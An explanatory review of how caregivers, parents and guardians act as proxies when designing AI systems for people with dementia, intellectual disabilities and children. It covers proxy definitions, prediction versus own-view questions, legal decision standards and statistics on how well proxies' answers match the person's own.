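# When caregivers, parents and guardians speak for the people who use AI

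## Who speaks for AI's users when the users do not speak for themselves?

Companies and research teams build AI systems for people with dementia, for people with intellectual disabilities or difficulty communicating, and for children. The systems include reminder apps, companion robots, speech aids, tutoring programs and chatbots. Before building a product, designers usually ask the people who will use it what it should do. For these groups, they often ask someone else, such as a daughter, nurse, parent or teacher, whose answers help determine how the system behaves. Designers call this person a proxy, as do health researchers, who have long asked relatives about patients too ill or confused to fill in a questionnaire.

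Suppose a company makes an AI assistant for a woman with mild dementia. It runs on her phone and a speaker in her kitchen, reminds her about pills and appointments, and can pay for things. During set-up, the company asks her son whether the assistant should let her change her own reminders, make small payments without his approval, or go out without alerting him. His answers become the settings, and nobody asks her the same questions.

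The woman is the primary user, meaning the person who will use the system or whose daily life the designers build it around. Her son is the proxy, because he answers on her behalf. What she would say about herself is a self-report, and what he says about her is a proxy report. The company's questions are a small piece of elicitation, the step in which designers find out what people want from a system, whether by interview, workshop, survey or rating. The steps that then turn those wants into requirements, written behaviour rules, default settings or training data make up the specification process. A remark like "I'd worry if I didn't know she was out" goes in at one end, and a default that messages him whenever the front door opens can come out at the other. (Whether he has given his own opinion or his guess at hers is a further matter, and so is whether relatives lean toward caution.)

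### Proxies, bystanders and guardians

Some researchers use the word "proxy" more strictly than others. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack, McDonnell and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work on technology for disabled people, uses it only for someone whom researchers ask, instead of a disabled person, about that person's thoughts, preferences or behaviour. A caregiver who talks about caregiving is not a proxy by this definition. If the company asked the son how many alerts he could put up with in a working day, he would be speaking for himself.

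*Surfacing the Voices of People with Dementia* (Dai and Moffatt, 2021) uses "proxy" more loosely, for relatives, practitioners and experts who help a person express their thoughts and opinions. In one interview, a woman with vascular dementia recalled being unable to talk during an earlier visit from a social worker. Her neighbour, who was also her caregiver, explained that she stutters when she is nervous, and reassured her that this interviewer had not come to criticise. On the strict definition, the neighbour was not acting as a proxy at that moment, because the woman was still answering for herself. So in a study that "included proxies", the people being studied may have taken part with help or been absent, and it is worth checking which.

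A system also affects people who neither use it nor speak for anyone. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) reserve "primary stakeholders" for people whom a system clearly and directly affects. Secondary stakeholders are connected to it indirectly, like forum users whose posts become training data. The pharmacist who fills the woman's prescriptions is in a similar position. The assistant may slightly affect the pharmacist's work, but no one relies on the pharmacist to say what the woman wants.

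A carer can speak for someone else while also having interests of their own. The son who speaks for his mother receives the alerts on his phone, so he has his own stake in how many there are. *Beyond the Meeting* (2026), a study of how stroke researchers involve patients and the public, describes carers in this double position. Some groups valued carers for helping survivors take part, others included carers as members with their own views, and participants mostly did not examine the overlap. Where people with severe strokes are missing from a group, its carers may become their proxies without anyone deciding that they should.

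A legal guardian has the authority to make certain decisions for another person, whereas a proxy only supplies an answer and needs no appointment to do so. Firman, Bigham and colleagues (2026) describe the UK's rules on consent to research in *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research*. The rules presume that an adult can decide, call for support with the decision, and let a parent or guardian consent only if the adult lacks capacity. For a child, a parent or guardian must consent, and researchers seek the child's own agreement where appropriate. By the standard for adults, the woman in the example would keep her own decisions unless someone showed that she could not make them. Her son may have no legal power over her, in which case a settings page that takes his word on her payments gives him control that no court has granted.

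### Who answers, and why designers ask them

Dementia projects turn to spouses, adult children, paid carers, therapists, and the staff and volunteers of care facilities, who see different parts of a person's life. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for people with cognitive impairment, drew on 14 caregivers. Six were clinicians, who met patients mainly in clinical settings and interpreted their behaviour in medical terms. The other eight were relatives who knew the patients from living with them. According to the study, both groups' accounts may not fully capture what the patients preferred or how far they resisted the system's limits on them.

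Researchers sometimes consider the severity of an intellectual disability, not just the diagnosis, when deciding whether people speak for themselves. In the Dutch study *Health support of people with intellectual disability* (2024), adults with intellectual disabilities joined focus groups themselves, and family members took part only on behalf of people with severe or profound disabilities.

Some proxies stand a good deal further from the user than a relative does. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, meaning methods that give the people a system affects some part in its design, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They found project teams relying on what they call "proxy-based participation", and they include in it:

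- Human stand-ins. On one education project, educators played the part of children to help design how a robot should interact with them. Another team recruited colleagues at its own company who shared a background with the intended users. A third relied on policymakers to summarise what users were saying.
- Specialists in user experience, who carry messages between participants and engineers. One interviewee on the engineering side "hardly got to talk to them at all", "them" being the participants.
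- Algorithms. A team trains a model on a person's past choices and lets the model vote in that person's place.

Only the stand-ins take the user's place, as the son does. A user experience specialist relays what someone else has said and may lose some of it, and a model reproduces preferences the person may no longer hold.

Mack and colleagues found that most papers gave no reason for asking proxies. Those that did mentioned sparing participants effort, drawing on the expertise of specialists or caregivers, and getting around communication difficulties. In one case, some participants had trouble speaking, so the researchers asked staff beforehand what each person was interested in. In a survey of people with motor impairments, someone else often filled in the form because the user was a child or had difficulty completing it.

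Consent rules also help explain why relatives speak for users, but they explain less than they first seem to. A parent who signs a consent form allows a child to take part, but this doesn't require the parent to answer the questions. In practice, a team that finds consent difficult can leave the person out and keep the relative. *Technology Caregiving* (2026), a review of research on how older adults get help with their devices, found that some studies recruited people with cognitive impairment and others screened them out. Even studies that aimed to include a range of cognitive ability required participants to be able to consent independently. A public-sector interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that children had no agency in the project because "by law they're not capable of making decisions".

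Studies can also leave out people with intellectual disabilities without explicitly excluding them. Firman and colleagues mention studies that recruit from lists of driving-licence holders or demand a lot of reading and writing.

Short timelines and thin budgets also lead researchers to use proxies, and Delgado and colleagues heard about both in industry, universities and the public sector. One researcher said the team had started "with the people we could easily contact", and conceded that those it left out were the ones it most hoped to benefit. This reason probably deserves the most suspicion, because it has nothing to do with whether the user could have answered. Mack and colleagues want researchers to ask themselves whether a proxy is justified or just easier than learning to communicate in the participant's own way. In the example, the woman with mild dementia can very likely say whether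 she wants to change her own reminders, so the company could hardly claim that it had to ask her son, who is simply quicker to reach.

### How common the practice is

The best count of proxy use in accessibility research is now dated. Mack and colleagues read 506 accessibility papers published between 2010 and 2019 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, and ASSETS, a conference on accessible computing. Of these, 477 included a study with users, and 38 of those (8.0%) used proxies. Disabled people also took part in 32 of the 38. Specialists such as therapists and teachers served as proxies in 25 papers and caregivers in 17, with some papers using both.

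The 8% average is low partly because over 43% of all the papers concerned blind people and people with low vision, who can generally answer an interviewer without help. The rate was nearer one in five for the groups that matter most here, though the numbers are very small: proxies appeared in 7 of the 31 papers on autism (22.6%), 3 of the 14 on intellectual or developmental disability (21.4%) and 8 of the 46 on cognitive impairment (17.4%). No paper on deaf or hard-of-hearing people used a proxy.

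The count is also somewhat uncertain. The coders agreed less about what counted as proxy use (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they did on average across all their categories (0.76), perhaps because a carer can easily slip from one role into another. The paper's figures are also not quite consistent. Subtracting 32 from 38 leaves six papers that included proxies but no disabled participants, while another passage gives 18 papers that had specialists or caregivers as proxies and no disabled or older participants. Even 18 would be under 4% of the user studies. In accessibility research of that decade, most proxies took part alongside the people they spoke for.

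Delgado and colleagues cite eleven papers as examples of human stand-ins but do not give a comparable rate for AI. They did find that participants of any kind had little influence. Elicitation was the main activity in 68 of the 80 projects, and 57 of those 68 consulted their participants only once. All 80 gave participants some say over the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, for instance what it should optimise, and none let them decide against using AI. The son is in much the same position. He gets one conversation about three switches, after the company has already decided which switches to offer. These papers predate the current generation of AI assistants, and practice may have changed since.

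Nobody seems to have repeated the proxy count for papers after 2019. Newer reviews mostly measure whether disabled people took part at all. The closest to a proxy count is in a review of 142 papers on robots for autistic people, led by Naba Rizvi, an autistic computer scientist at the University of California San Diego. According to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), 17.7% of the papers, or about 25, consulted only therapists, caretakers or special educators, and nearly 90% had no input from autistic people in the design process. UC San Diego's news article on the review, *computer science researchers are getting it wrong*, describes the second figure as the share of researchers who never asked autistic people whether they needed the robots. That is a stronger claim than the review supports, since a design process can ignore people in other ways too.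 Still, the 17.7% that consulted only proxies is a far higher share than any in the earlier survey, even though many of the intended users of these robots can speak.

*Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications* (Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies of health AI for disabled people and found that six (6.5%) actively involved disabled people, through co-design or by having users check the result. The figure probably understates involvement in assistive products, because many of the 93 studies concerned systems that diagnose a condition or predict its course, where the people affected are patients more than users. The other 87 studies did not necessarily ask a proxy, and some will have asked nobody.

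Recent papers describe many systems that were designed or tested without input from the people meant to use them. *Developing assistive technology to support reminiscence therapy* (2025), which treats caregivers as proxies for people with dementia, found that teams had gathered requirements before development for only about 30% of existing systems. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reviews attempts to make websites usable for disabled people. Many of the studies it covers used their own authors, students or developers in place of end users, and a fair number reported no participants. A son who has known his mother all his life can speak for her much better than a developer who is guessing, but his answers may still differ from hers, and researchers can test how much by asking them both.

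## What exactly is the proxy being asked?

Comparing a mother's answers with her son's is only useful if everyone knows which question he was answering. "What does she want?" sounds like a single question, but he could take it in at least four ways. Suppose the company asks him about one of its three switches, the one that decides whether she can go out without the assistant alerting him, and words the question differently each time:

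- "What would she say?" That where she goes is her own business. The alert stays off.
- "What is good for her?" The daily walk keeps her fit and cheerful, so nothing should put her off it, but somebody ought to know if she is still out after dark. The alert comes on in the evening.
- "How do you see her situation?" She is less steady than she lets on, and in the spring a neighbour had to walk her home. This describes her and doesn't choose a setting, though a designer who read it would probably switch the alert on for good.
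- "What do you want for yourself?" To get through a working day without checking his phone. One message to say that she is home would do.

He can give all four answers sincerely. If the settings page offers only "Alert me when she goes out: yes or no", he will answer whichever question comes to mind, and the company can't tell from his tick which question he answered.

Carers run into this problem themselves. In *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, Caiels, Rand and colleagues (2019) talked to 35 paid and eight unpaid carers about filling in a quality-of-life questionnaire for someone else. One paid carer looked after a man who would happily eat every caramel bar in a supermarket. The carer stopped him for his health, and so expected him to say he wasn't getting all the food and drink he wanted. Several paid carers also thought that nobody who receives care can have as much control over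 daily life as they want, whatever the person might say. Almost all the carers liked the idea of two sets of answer boxes, one for their own opinion and one for the answer they thought the person would give.

### Two questions and two gaps

Rand, Caiels and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, built a questionnaire with those two sets of boxes. They took the distinction from a framework that Pickard and Knight had proposed in 2005 for questionnaires about health. It covers two of the four questions above. A prediction question asks the proxy how the person would answer, and an own-view question asks for the proxy's own opinion of the person's situation. (Health researchers call these the "proxy-patient" or "proxy-person" perspective and the "proxy-proxy" perspective.)

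Together with the person's self-report, that makes three scores and two gaps between them. Pickard and Knight call the distance between the self-report and the prediction the inter-rater gap, and it reflects how well the proxy understands the person's view. The intra-proxy gap is the distance between the proxy's prediction and the same proxy's own view. On one scale, the two add up:

self-report − own view = (self-report − prediction) + (prediction − own view)

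Suppose the mother rates her life at 8 out of 10. Her son expects her to say 7 but would rate it 5 himself. The inter-rater gap is 1 and the intra-proxy gap is 2, so he predicts her answer fairly well but disagrees with it. If the company had asked only for his own view, it would see a gap of 3 and might wrongly conclude that he doesn't know how she rates her life.

When the person can't answer at all, researchers can measure only the intra-proxy gap. Silarova, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer among unpaid carers*, measured it in 313 carers in England, each looking after someone with dementia who could not complete a questionnaire even with help. The carers also filled in a form about their own lives, so the same people answered three of the four questions.

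For personal cleanliness and comfort, 42% of carers chose the top rating as their own view, while 71% thought the person would choose it. For a clean and comfortable home, the figures were 61% and 75%. For personal safety, both were 58%. For dignity, more carers chose the top rating themselves (29%) than expected the person to (21%). When rating their own lives, only 7% of carers gave the top rating to having space and time to themselves. Nobody can check the carers' predictions against the views of the people concerned. But the carers thought they disagreed with the people they cared for more on some topics than others, so it isn't safe to assume that the gap between a carer's own opinion and their guess at the person's is the same for every topic.

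### How real questionnaires put the request

Developers of the common questionnaires have often chosen one of the two questions. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) describes how the main questionnaires differ. Proxies completing DEMQOL, a quality-of-life questionnaire for people with dementia, are told to give the answer they think their relative would give. In the family version of QOL-AD, designed for people with Alzheimer's disease, proxies are told to rate the relative's situation as they themselves see it.

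EQ-5D, a short general health questionnaire widely used by health economists, has had one version that asks for the proxy's own view and another that asks the proxy to predict the person's answer. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that EuroQol, the developer of EQ-5D, now supplies only the own-view version and lets researchers reword it as a prediction question with permission. In ASCOT-Proxy, Rand and colleagues' questionnaire, the proxy ticks one box under "My opinion: What I think" and another under "What I think the person I represent thinks".

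A busy relative could easily miss the difference between an own-view question and a prediction question, because the wording can differ by only a few words. Dagne and colleagues give "How much pain do you think the patient is experiencing?" as an own-view question. Replacing "is experiencing" with "would say they are experiencing" makes it a prediction question.

Some instructions blur the line further. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy reporting in health*, reviewed 12 studies of proxy reporting and found that the wording varied even between studies meant to ask the same thing. In one, researchers asked carers of people with cancer to imagine how they themselves would feel with the patient's diagnosis, which is yet another question. How the son would feel about being tracked is not much of a guide to how his mother feels about it.

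None of the 12 studies checked whether proxies had followed the instruction. *Examining the face validity of the EQ-HWB-9 in dementia*, an interview study, offers some reassurance. Caregivers of people with dementia generally understood that they should give their own view and tried to do so. They found this hard when rating pain, sadness and anxiety, especially if the person could no longer communicate well. One participant worried about loyalty as well as accuracy, saying, "If I rate her too poorly, it reflects badly on my mother."

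### Does the wording change the answer?

The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Engel and colleagues, which pooled 96 studies published between 1999 and 2023 in which people with dementia and their proxies completed the same quality-of-life questionnaire. Many studies reported several scores, so the pool contains 635 observations, each comparing an average self-report with an average proxy report. Of these, 501 came from own-view questions and 62 from prediction questions. For the other 72, the original papers were unclear about which question the proxies had answered.

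The researchers combined different scales using the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A positive SMD means the proxies gave lower ratings.

- Own-view questions: SMD 0.532 (95% confidence interval 0.456 to 0.609)
- Prediction questions: SMD 0.250 (0.116 to 0.384)
- Question unclear: SMD 0.594 (0.469 to 0.718)

Proxies who gave their own view rated the person's life about half a standard deviation worse than the person did, while proxies who predicted the person's rating put it about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. At face value, asking for a prediction halves the gap.

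That probably overstates the advantage of the prediction question. Only two of the 96 studies used both wordings, so nearly all of the contrast is between different studies, with different patients, relatives and questionnaires. The questionnaires are a particular worry because DEMQOL and its offshoots supplied 36 of the 62 prediction observations and none of the own-view ones. On the main DEMQOL scale, proxies rated quality of life slightly higher than the people with dementia did (94.30 against 92.24), so the smaller gap may be partly due to DEMQOL rather than to predicting. On the 13-item QOL-AD, which researchers have used with both wordings, the gap was no smaller for predictions (4.30 points, against 4.18 for own views), though only three studies supplied the prediction figures.

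A small SMD also doesn't show that individual proxies guess well, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Six of the studies reported how closely each proxy's ratings matched those of the person they spoke for, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.36 when proxies predicted the person's ratings and 0.26 when they gave their own views. Engel and colleagues class anything under 0.5 as poor.

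A fairer test asks both questions in the same study. In the meta-analysis, only Bosboom and colleagues (2012) and Leontjevas and colleagues (2016) did this. Tol, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) ran another such study, *How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?*, with 120 patients at a Dutch orthopaedic clinic, none of them cognitively impaired. The relative or friend who came with each patient answered both versions of EQ-5D in random order.

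*Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* (Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) covered 63 residents of Australian aged-care homes, 41 of whom had mild-to-moderate cognitive impairment. Each resident completed QOL-ACC, a quality-of-life questionnaire for people in aged care, and one of their family members completed both proxy versions. The table gives the average scores from all four studies. Higher scores mean better quality of life. Because the scales differ, scores can be compared only within a row.

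| Study and questionnaire | Self-report | Prediction | Own view | Self-report minus prediction | Prediction minus own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom and colleagues, QOL-AD | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Leontjevas and colleagues, EQ-5D-3L | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Tol and colleagues, EQ-5D-5L | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues, QOL-ACC | 0.768 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.126 | −0.024 |

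In the top three rows, the prediction falls between the self-report and the proxy's own view, as we would expect from the meta-analysis. In the QOL-ACC study, family members also rated the residents' lives lower than the residents did, whichever question they answered. But their predictions were on average slightly further from the self-reports than their own views were, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

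Predictions did slightly better than relatives' own views on another measure, the concordance coefficient, scoring 0.557 against 0.507, where 1 is again perfect agreement. The results on the two measures are compatible, because concordance depends partly on whether proxies can tell residents who rate their lives highly from those who don't, and relatives who always guess too low can still do that. But the confidence intervals around the two coefficients overlap heavily. Every relative also gave their own view before their prediction, so the first answer may have influenced the second, and 17.5% of the relatives rarely or never visited.

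Asking for a prediction probably brings a proxy somewhat closer to the person's own answer, though nobody has established by how much, and a gap usually remains. A better reason to keep the questions separate is that readers then know which question each answer addresses. Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, makes this case to health economists, arguing that they should record a caregiver's observations separately from the caregiver's attempt to see things as the person does. However, all of these studies were about quality of life, not what a device should be allowed to do. The son may be better or worse at predicting his mother's view of a door alert than her view of her health.

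### Which answer should count?

Even with separate answers, the company has to decide which one to follow when it sets the switch. Ethics and law offer three standards for deciding on another person's behalf.

Substituted judgement tells a decision-maker to choose what the person would have chosen. It corresponds naturally to the prediction question, and *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* uses the term for that task, in which proxies had to rate health states as they thought the older adult would. The two match less closely in dementia, because a prediction question usually concerns what the person would say today, whereas substituted judgement usually means what she would choose if she could still make the decision, which depends on the views she held before she became ill. A woman who was careful with money for sixty years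 may now enjoy giving it away. Her son could correctly predict what she would say today and still not know whether he ought to speak for her present wishes or her earlier ones.

The main argument for substituted judgement is that it lets people's own values go on governing their lives after they lose the ability to decide. The usual objection is that proxies often guess wrong, as studies of relatives predicting patients' treatment choices have found. Proxies also have little evidence to use when someone has never been able to form or express a view on the matter. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied substituted judgement to the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound lifelong intellectual disability. The judges had to ask what he would have chosen about chemotherapy if he had been able to understand his situation.

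Under the best-interests standard, the proxy must answer "What is good for her?" and choose accordingly. The standard can be applied even when nobody knows the person's wishes, and it gives others grounds to intervene when a choice would do serious harm. Courts commonly apply it to children. Critics object that decision-makers can mistake their own idea of a good life, or their own anxiety, for the person's interests. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to limit this risk. It requires anyone deciding for an adult who lacks capacity to consider that adult's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, as far as they can reasonably find them out, though other considerations can outweigh them.

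The "will and preferences" standard comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it obliges states to provide any support they may need to exercise it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty interprets this strictly, saying that states should replace systems in which one person decides for another with systems that support people in deciding for themselves. It also says that if serious efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, those involved should act on the best interpretation of the adult's will and preferences rather than on best interests. A proxy's knowledge of the person can still help others understand what the person is expressing through words, gestures or habits.

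The argument for this standard is equality. Other adults may make unwise choices without losing the right to choose, so no one should lose that right because of a disability. Critics of the standard point to people whose wishes conflict, such as a man who has always wanted to stay in his own home and now tries to walk out into traffic at night, and to people whose wishes nobody can make out. In such cases, they say, proxies may still be using their own judgement and calling it "best interpretation". When they ratified the treaty, Australia and Canada both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

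The woman with mild dementia can probably still decide about the door alert herself, so the three standards lead to nearly the same result, and the company would ask her. Her son wants fewer interruptions at work, which the company could address separately by changing how his phone handles messages.

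## How far do proxy answers depart from the person's own?

The company could ask the mother and the son its three questions separately and see how often their answers match. Health researchers have made similar comparisons for decades, asking people and their proxies to rate the person's well-being or to choose between medical treatments. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as a match.

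### What counts as agreement

Suppose five people rate their own lives out of 10, and a son or daughter predicts each rating:

| Dyad | Self-report | Proxy's prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The proxies put the five people in the right order and the right distance apart, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, the highest possible. But every proxy rating is 2 points too low. Readers need both figures, because the correlation doesn't reveal this error and the 2-point gap doesn't reveal how well the proxies can tell a contented parent from an unhappy one.

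The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the ratings of each person are close together relative to the differences between people. These dyads score 1 on the "consistency" version, which excludes a constant gap between raters, and 0.56 on the "absolute agreement" version, which includes it. A Bland-Altman plot shows each dyad as a point, with the average of the two ratings on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. Here the five points would form a flat line at 2.

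If the self-reports are right, the 2-point gap is bias, meaning error in a consistent direction, and asking another thousand families would not shrink it. Random errors would mostly cancel out in the average, but averaging would not correct any one proxy's wrong answer.

### Ratings of well-being

Proxies also tend to give lower ratings than the person in conditions other than dementia. Rand and Caiels (2015), in *Using Proxies to assess Quality of Life*, reviewed 79 articles on adults and found this tendency in most of the studies that compared the two ratings, across conditions including cancer and schizophrenia. They call the effect weak and suggest that proxies may avoid both ends of the scale. Most people rate their own lives near the top, so a proxy who keeps to the middle will give lower ratings on average without being especially gloomy. In one study they cite, of 40 people with multiple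 sclerosis, family carers guessed too low for people who rated their lives highly and too high for those who rated them poorly. This supports the idea only weakly, because any two imperfect ratings of the same people tend to produce that pattern.

The largest comparison in intellectual disability, the DISQOL study, covered 614 adults and 874 proxies, both relatives and professional carers, in six international centres (*Self and proxy rating of quality of life in adults*, 2010). Self-reports and proxy reports were moderately associated in all five areas of life on the questionnaire. Average ratings differed on most individual questions, and the adults generally rated their lives higher than their proxies did, except on two questions about physical health. The gap depended most on how well the proxy knew the person and how severe the disability was. The abstract calls the overall result "good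 agreement", which seems generous for a moderate association with different averages on most questions.

Agreement was worse in a much smaller Austrian study of deaf adults with intellectual disabilities. In *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life in individuals*, Fellinger, Dall and colleagues (2020) turned an eight-question survey into an easy sign-language interview, with smiley faces for the answers. They interviewed people twice, six months apart, and 41 of the 61 participants completed both interviews. Up to three professional caregivers per person filled in the written survey, answering as they thought the person would.

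At the first interview, the intraclass correlations (ICCs) between the adults' ratings and each caregiver's ran from 0.23 to 0.39 for consistency and from 0.19 to 0.29 for absolute agreement. All were below 0.40, where Fellinger and colleagues begin the "fair to good" range. The adults rated their lives 0.41 to 0.60 points higher than the caregivers did on a scale from 1 to 5, a large gap equal to about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations of the self-reports. At the second interview, agreement improved, with consistency reaching 0.39 to 0.59, but the gap stayed about the same size.

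The caregivers agreed with one another much more closely than they agreed with the person (an average ICC of 0.61, against 0.31 at the first interview). Caregivers who work together see the same behaviour and talk to each other, so they may well share the same error. A designer who hears the same story from three staff members at one home could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Children's and parents' answers agree more closely. Power, Akhter and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural validation of the Bengali version KIDSCREEN-27 quality of life questionnaire*, interviewed 64 adolescents with cerebral palsy in rural Bangladesh and 173 without a disability, along with each one's main caregiver, usually the mother. The ICCs between adolescents' and caregivers' ratings ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. Caregivers gave lower average ratings than the adolescents in every area, and their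 overall scores were about 2.2 points lower in both groups, roughly a fifth of the scale's standard deviation of 10.

The size of the gap also depends on the questionnaire. In *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, patients averaged 35.7 on QOL-AD and carers rated them at 29.0, a difference of about one standard deviation. On EQ-5D, the short general health questionnaire, the same two groups both had a median of 0.7. The study had only about 50 respondents in all.

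### Feelings, facts and who is answering

Much of that variation comes from what the questions are about. Proxies agree most closely with the person on things they can see. Rand and Caiels describe a review of stroke studies in which agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 for everyday activities such as washing and dressing, and from 0.41 to 0.80 for quality of life. In a study of Parkinson's disease, the ICC was above 0.6 for mobility and daily activities but below 0.4 for stigma, thinking and communication. The young-onset dementia study also found clear gaps on psychological and social well-being but no significant gap on physical well-being.

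One exception is a Spanish study of Parkinson's disease, which found some of its best agreement on pain, possibly because the patients and their relatives spent so much time together. Proxies and the people they speak for can also agree on who is better or worse off but differ on how well off they are. Among the Bangladeshi adolescents without a disability, the ICC was 0.7 for both physical and psychological well-being, but the gap was 4.7 points for physical well-being, the largest of any area, and only 0.2 for psychological well-being.

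This means the son can probably tell the company fairly accurately how often his mother goes out, but less accurately whether the alerts would make her feel watched.

Rand and Caiels found that family members generally agreed with the person better than professionals did, especially about feelings. In a Spanish study of 222 dialysis patients, relatives agreed with the patients best, followed by nurses and then doctors. The nurses and doctors rated the patients' overall health slightly higher than the patients did. Professionals may agree less because they rely more on what they can observe, such as symptoms and help with washing. Other studies, including DISQOL, found no difference between relatives and staff.

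A Japanese study found the opposite order. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, surveyed 382 people aged 75 and over who had dementia and were receiving home care. Their nurses' ratings tracked the self-reports somewhat better than their families' ratings did (0.351 against 0.236), though both figures are low. Because the proxies and the people with dementia filled in different questionnaires, the study can't show which group came closer to the actual level. Some of the evidence in Rand and Caiels's review suggests that how often proxies see the person may matter more than their job or family tie.

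Proxies sometimes rate a person's life higher than the person does. In a Danish study of 143 people who had had a stroke, proxies rated overall quality of life and social life higher than the people themselves did. In a French study of 122 people with Alzheimer's disease, relatives gave lower ratings on most questions but overestimated self-esteem.

The dementia questionnaire DEMQOL may not be another exception, even though its average proxy score is slightly higher than its average self-report. The self-report version has 28 scored questions and the proxy version has 31, so the highest possible totals are 112 and 124. If the pooled averages of 92.24 and 94.30 are raw totals, the average self-report is about 76% of the way up its scale and the average proxy report about 68%. Smith, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia*,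 treated whether the two versions could share a scale as an open question.

### Predicting treatment choices

A yes-or-no choice is easier to mark right or wrong than a rating of someone's life. Medical researchers call a proxy who makes treatment decisions a "surrogate", and they test surrogates by giving the patient and the surrogate the same imaginary case. In one case, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and their heart then stops. The patient chooses what they would want, and the surrogate, usually a relative, predicts that choice.

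*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's preferences correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

Whether 68% is good depends on how often surrogates would be right by luck. If p is the share of patients who say yes and q is the share of surrogates who say yes, then surrogates who know nothing about their own patient will still match at this rate:

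chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If patients and surrogates each split evenly between yes and no, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If 80% of each group says yes, chance agreement rises to 68%, because both say yes 64% of the time and both say no 4% of the time. No single chance figure applies to the review, since some treatments were more popular than others. But when 80% of patients want a treatment, a surrogate who is right 68% of the time may be doing no better than chance, and would be right more often, 80% of the time, by always answering yes.

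Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a paper also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who were in a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than stroke, and the relatives or friends who had come with them. When asked to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment for a stroke, patient and surrogate gave the same answer in 96% of pairs. But 97.5% of each group wanted the drug, so about 95% of pairs would have matched by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.18.

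Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer (the kappa paradox), and they prefer another statistic, which came to 0.96. Their choice is reasonable for a hospital deciding how to treat stroke patients in general, but the surrogates identified only one of the five patients, out of 200, who did not want the drug. On a harder question, whether to join a trial that assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, patients and surrogates agreed 49% of the time, no better than chance, even though the surrogates rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10.

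Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Where a scenario gave no odds, the prediction depended on whether the outlook sounded good or bad. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Knowing the person well therefore gave surrogates no overall advantage over the rule, although they may still have known something particular about the person, since the two may have been right about different patients.

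The 68% average may also understate how well surrogates can predict patients' choices. It depends on which scenarios researchers wrote, and some were hard. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the 2006 review's breakdown, in which surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health and 58% of the time in scenarios involving dementia. Patients may also be unsure, and if someone would answer differently next month, even a perfect account of that person's values will sometimes miss today's answer. Bryant and colleagues gave people no "undecided" option, which can also make shared uncertainty look like disagreement. Shalowitz and colleagues think the 68% figure may instead overstate accuracy, because relatives making a real decision may find the medical facts harder to take in and may reason less clearly under stress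 and sorrow.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a slightly higher median accuracy of 71% in their review of studies involving dementia or other cognitive impairment. The middle half of results fell between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%, though the 100% came from a group in a 14-dyad study who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. They found nothing in the literature to show whether 71% is high or low.

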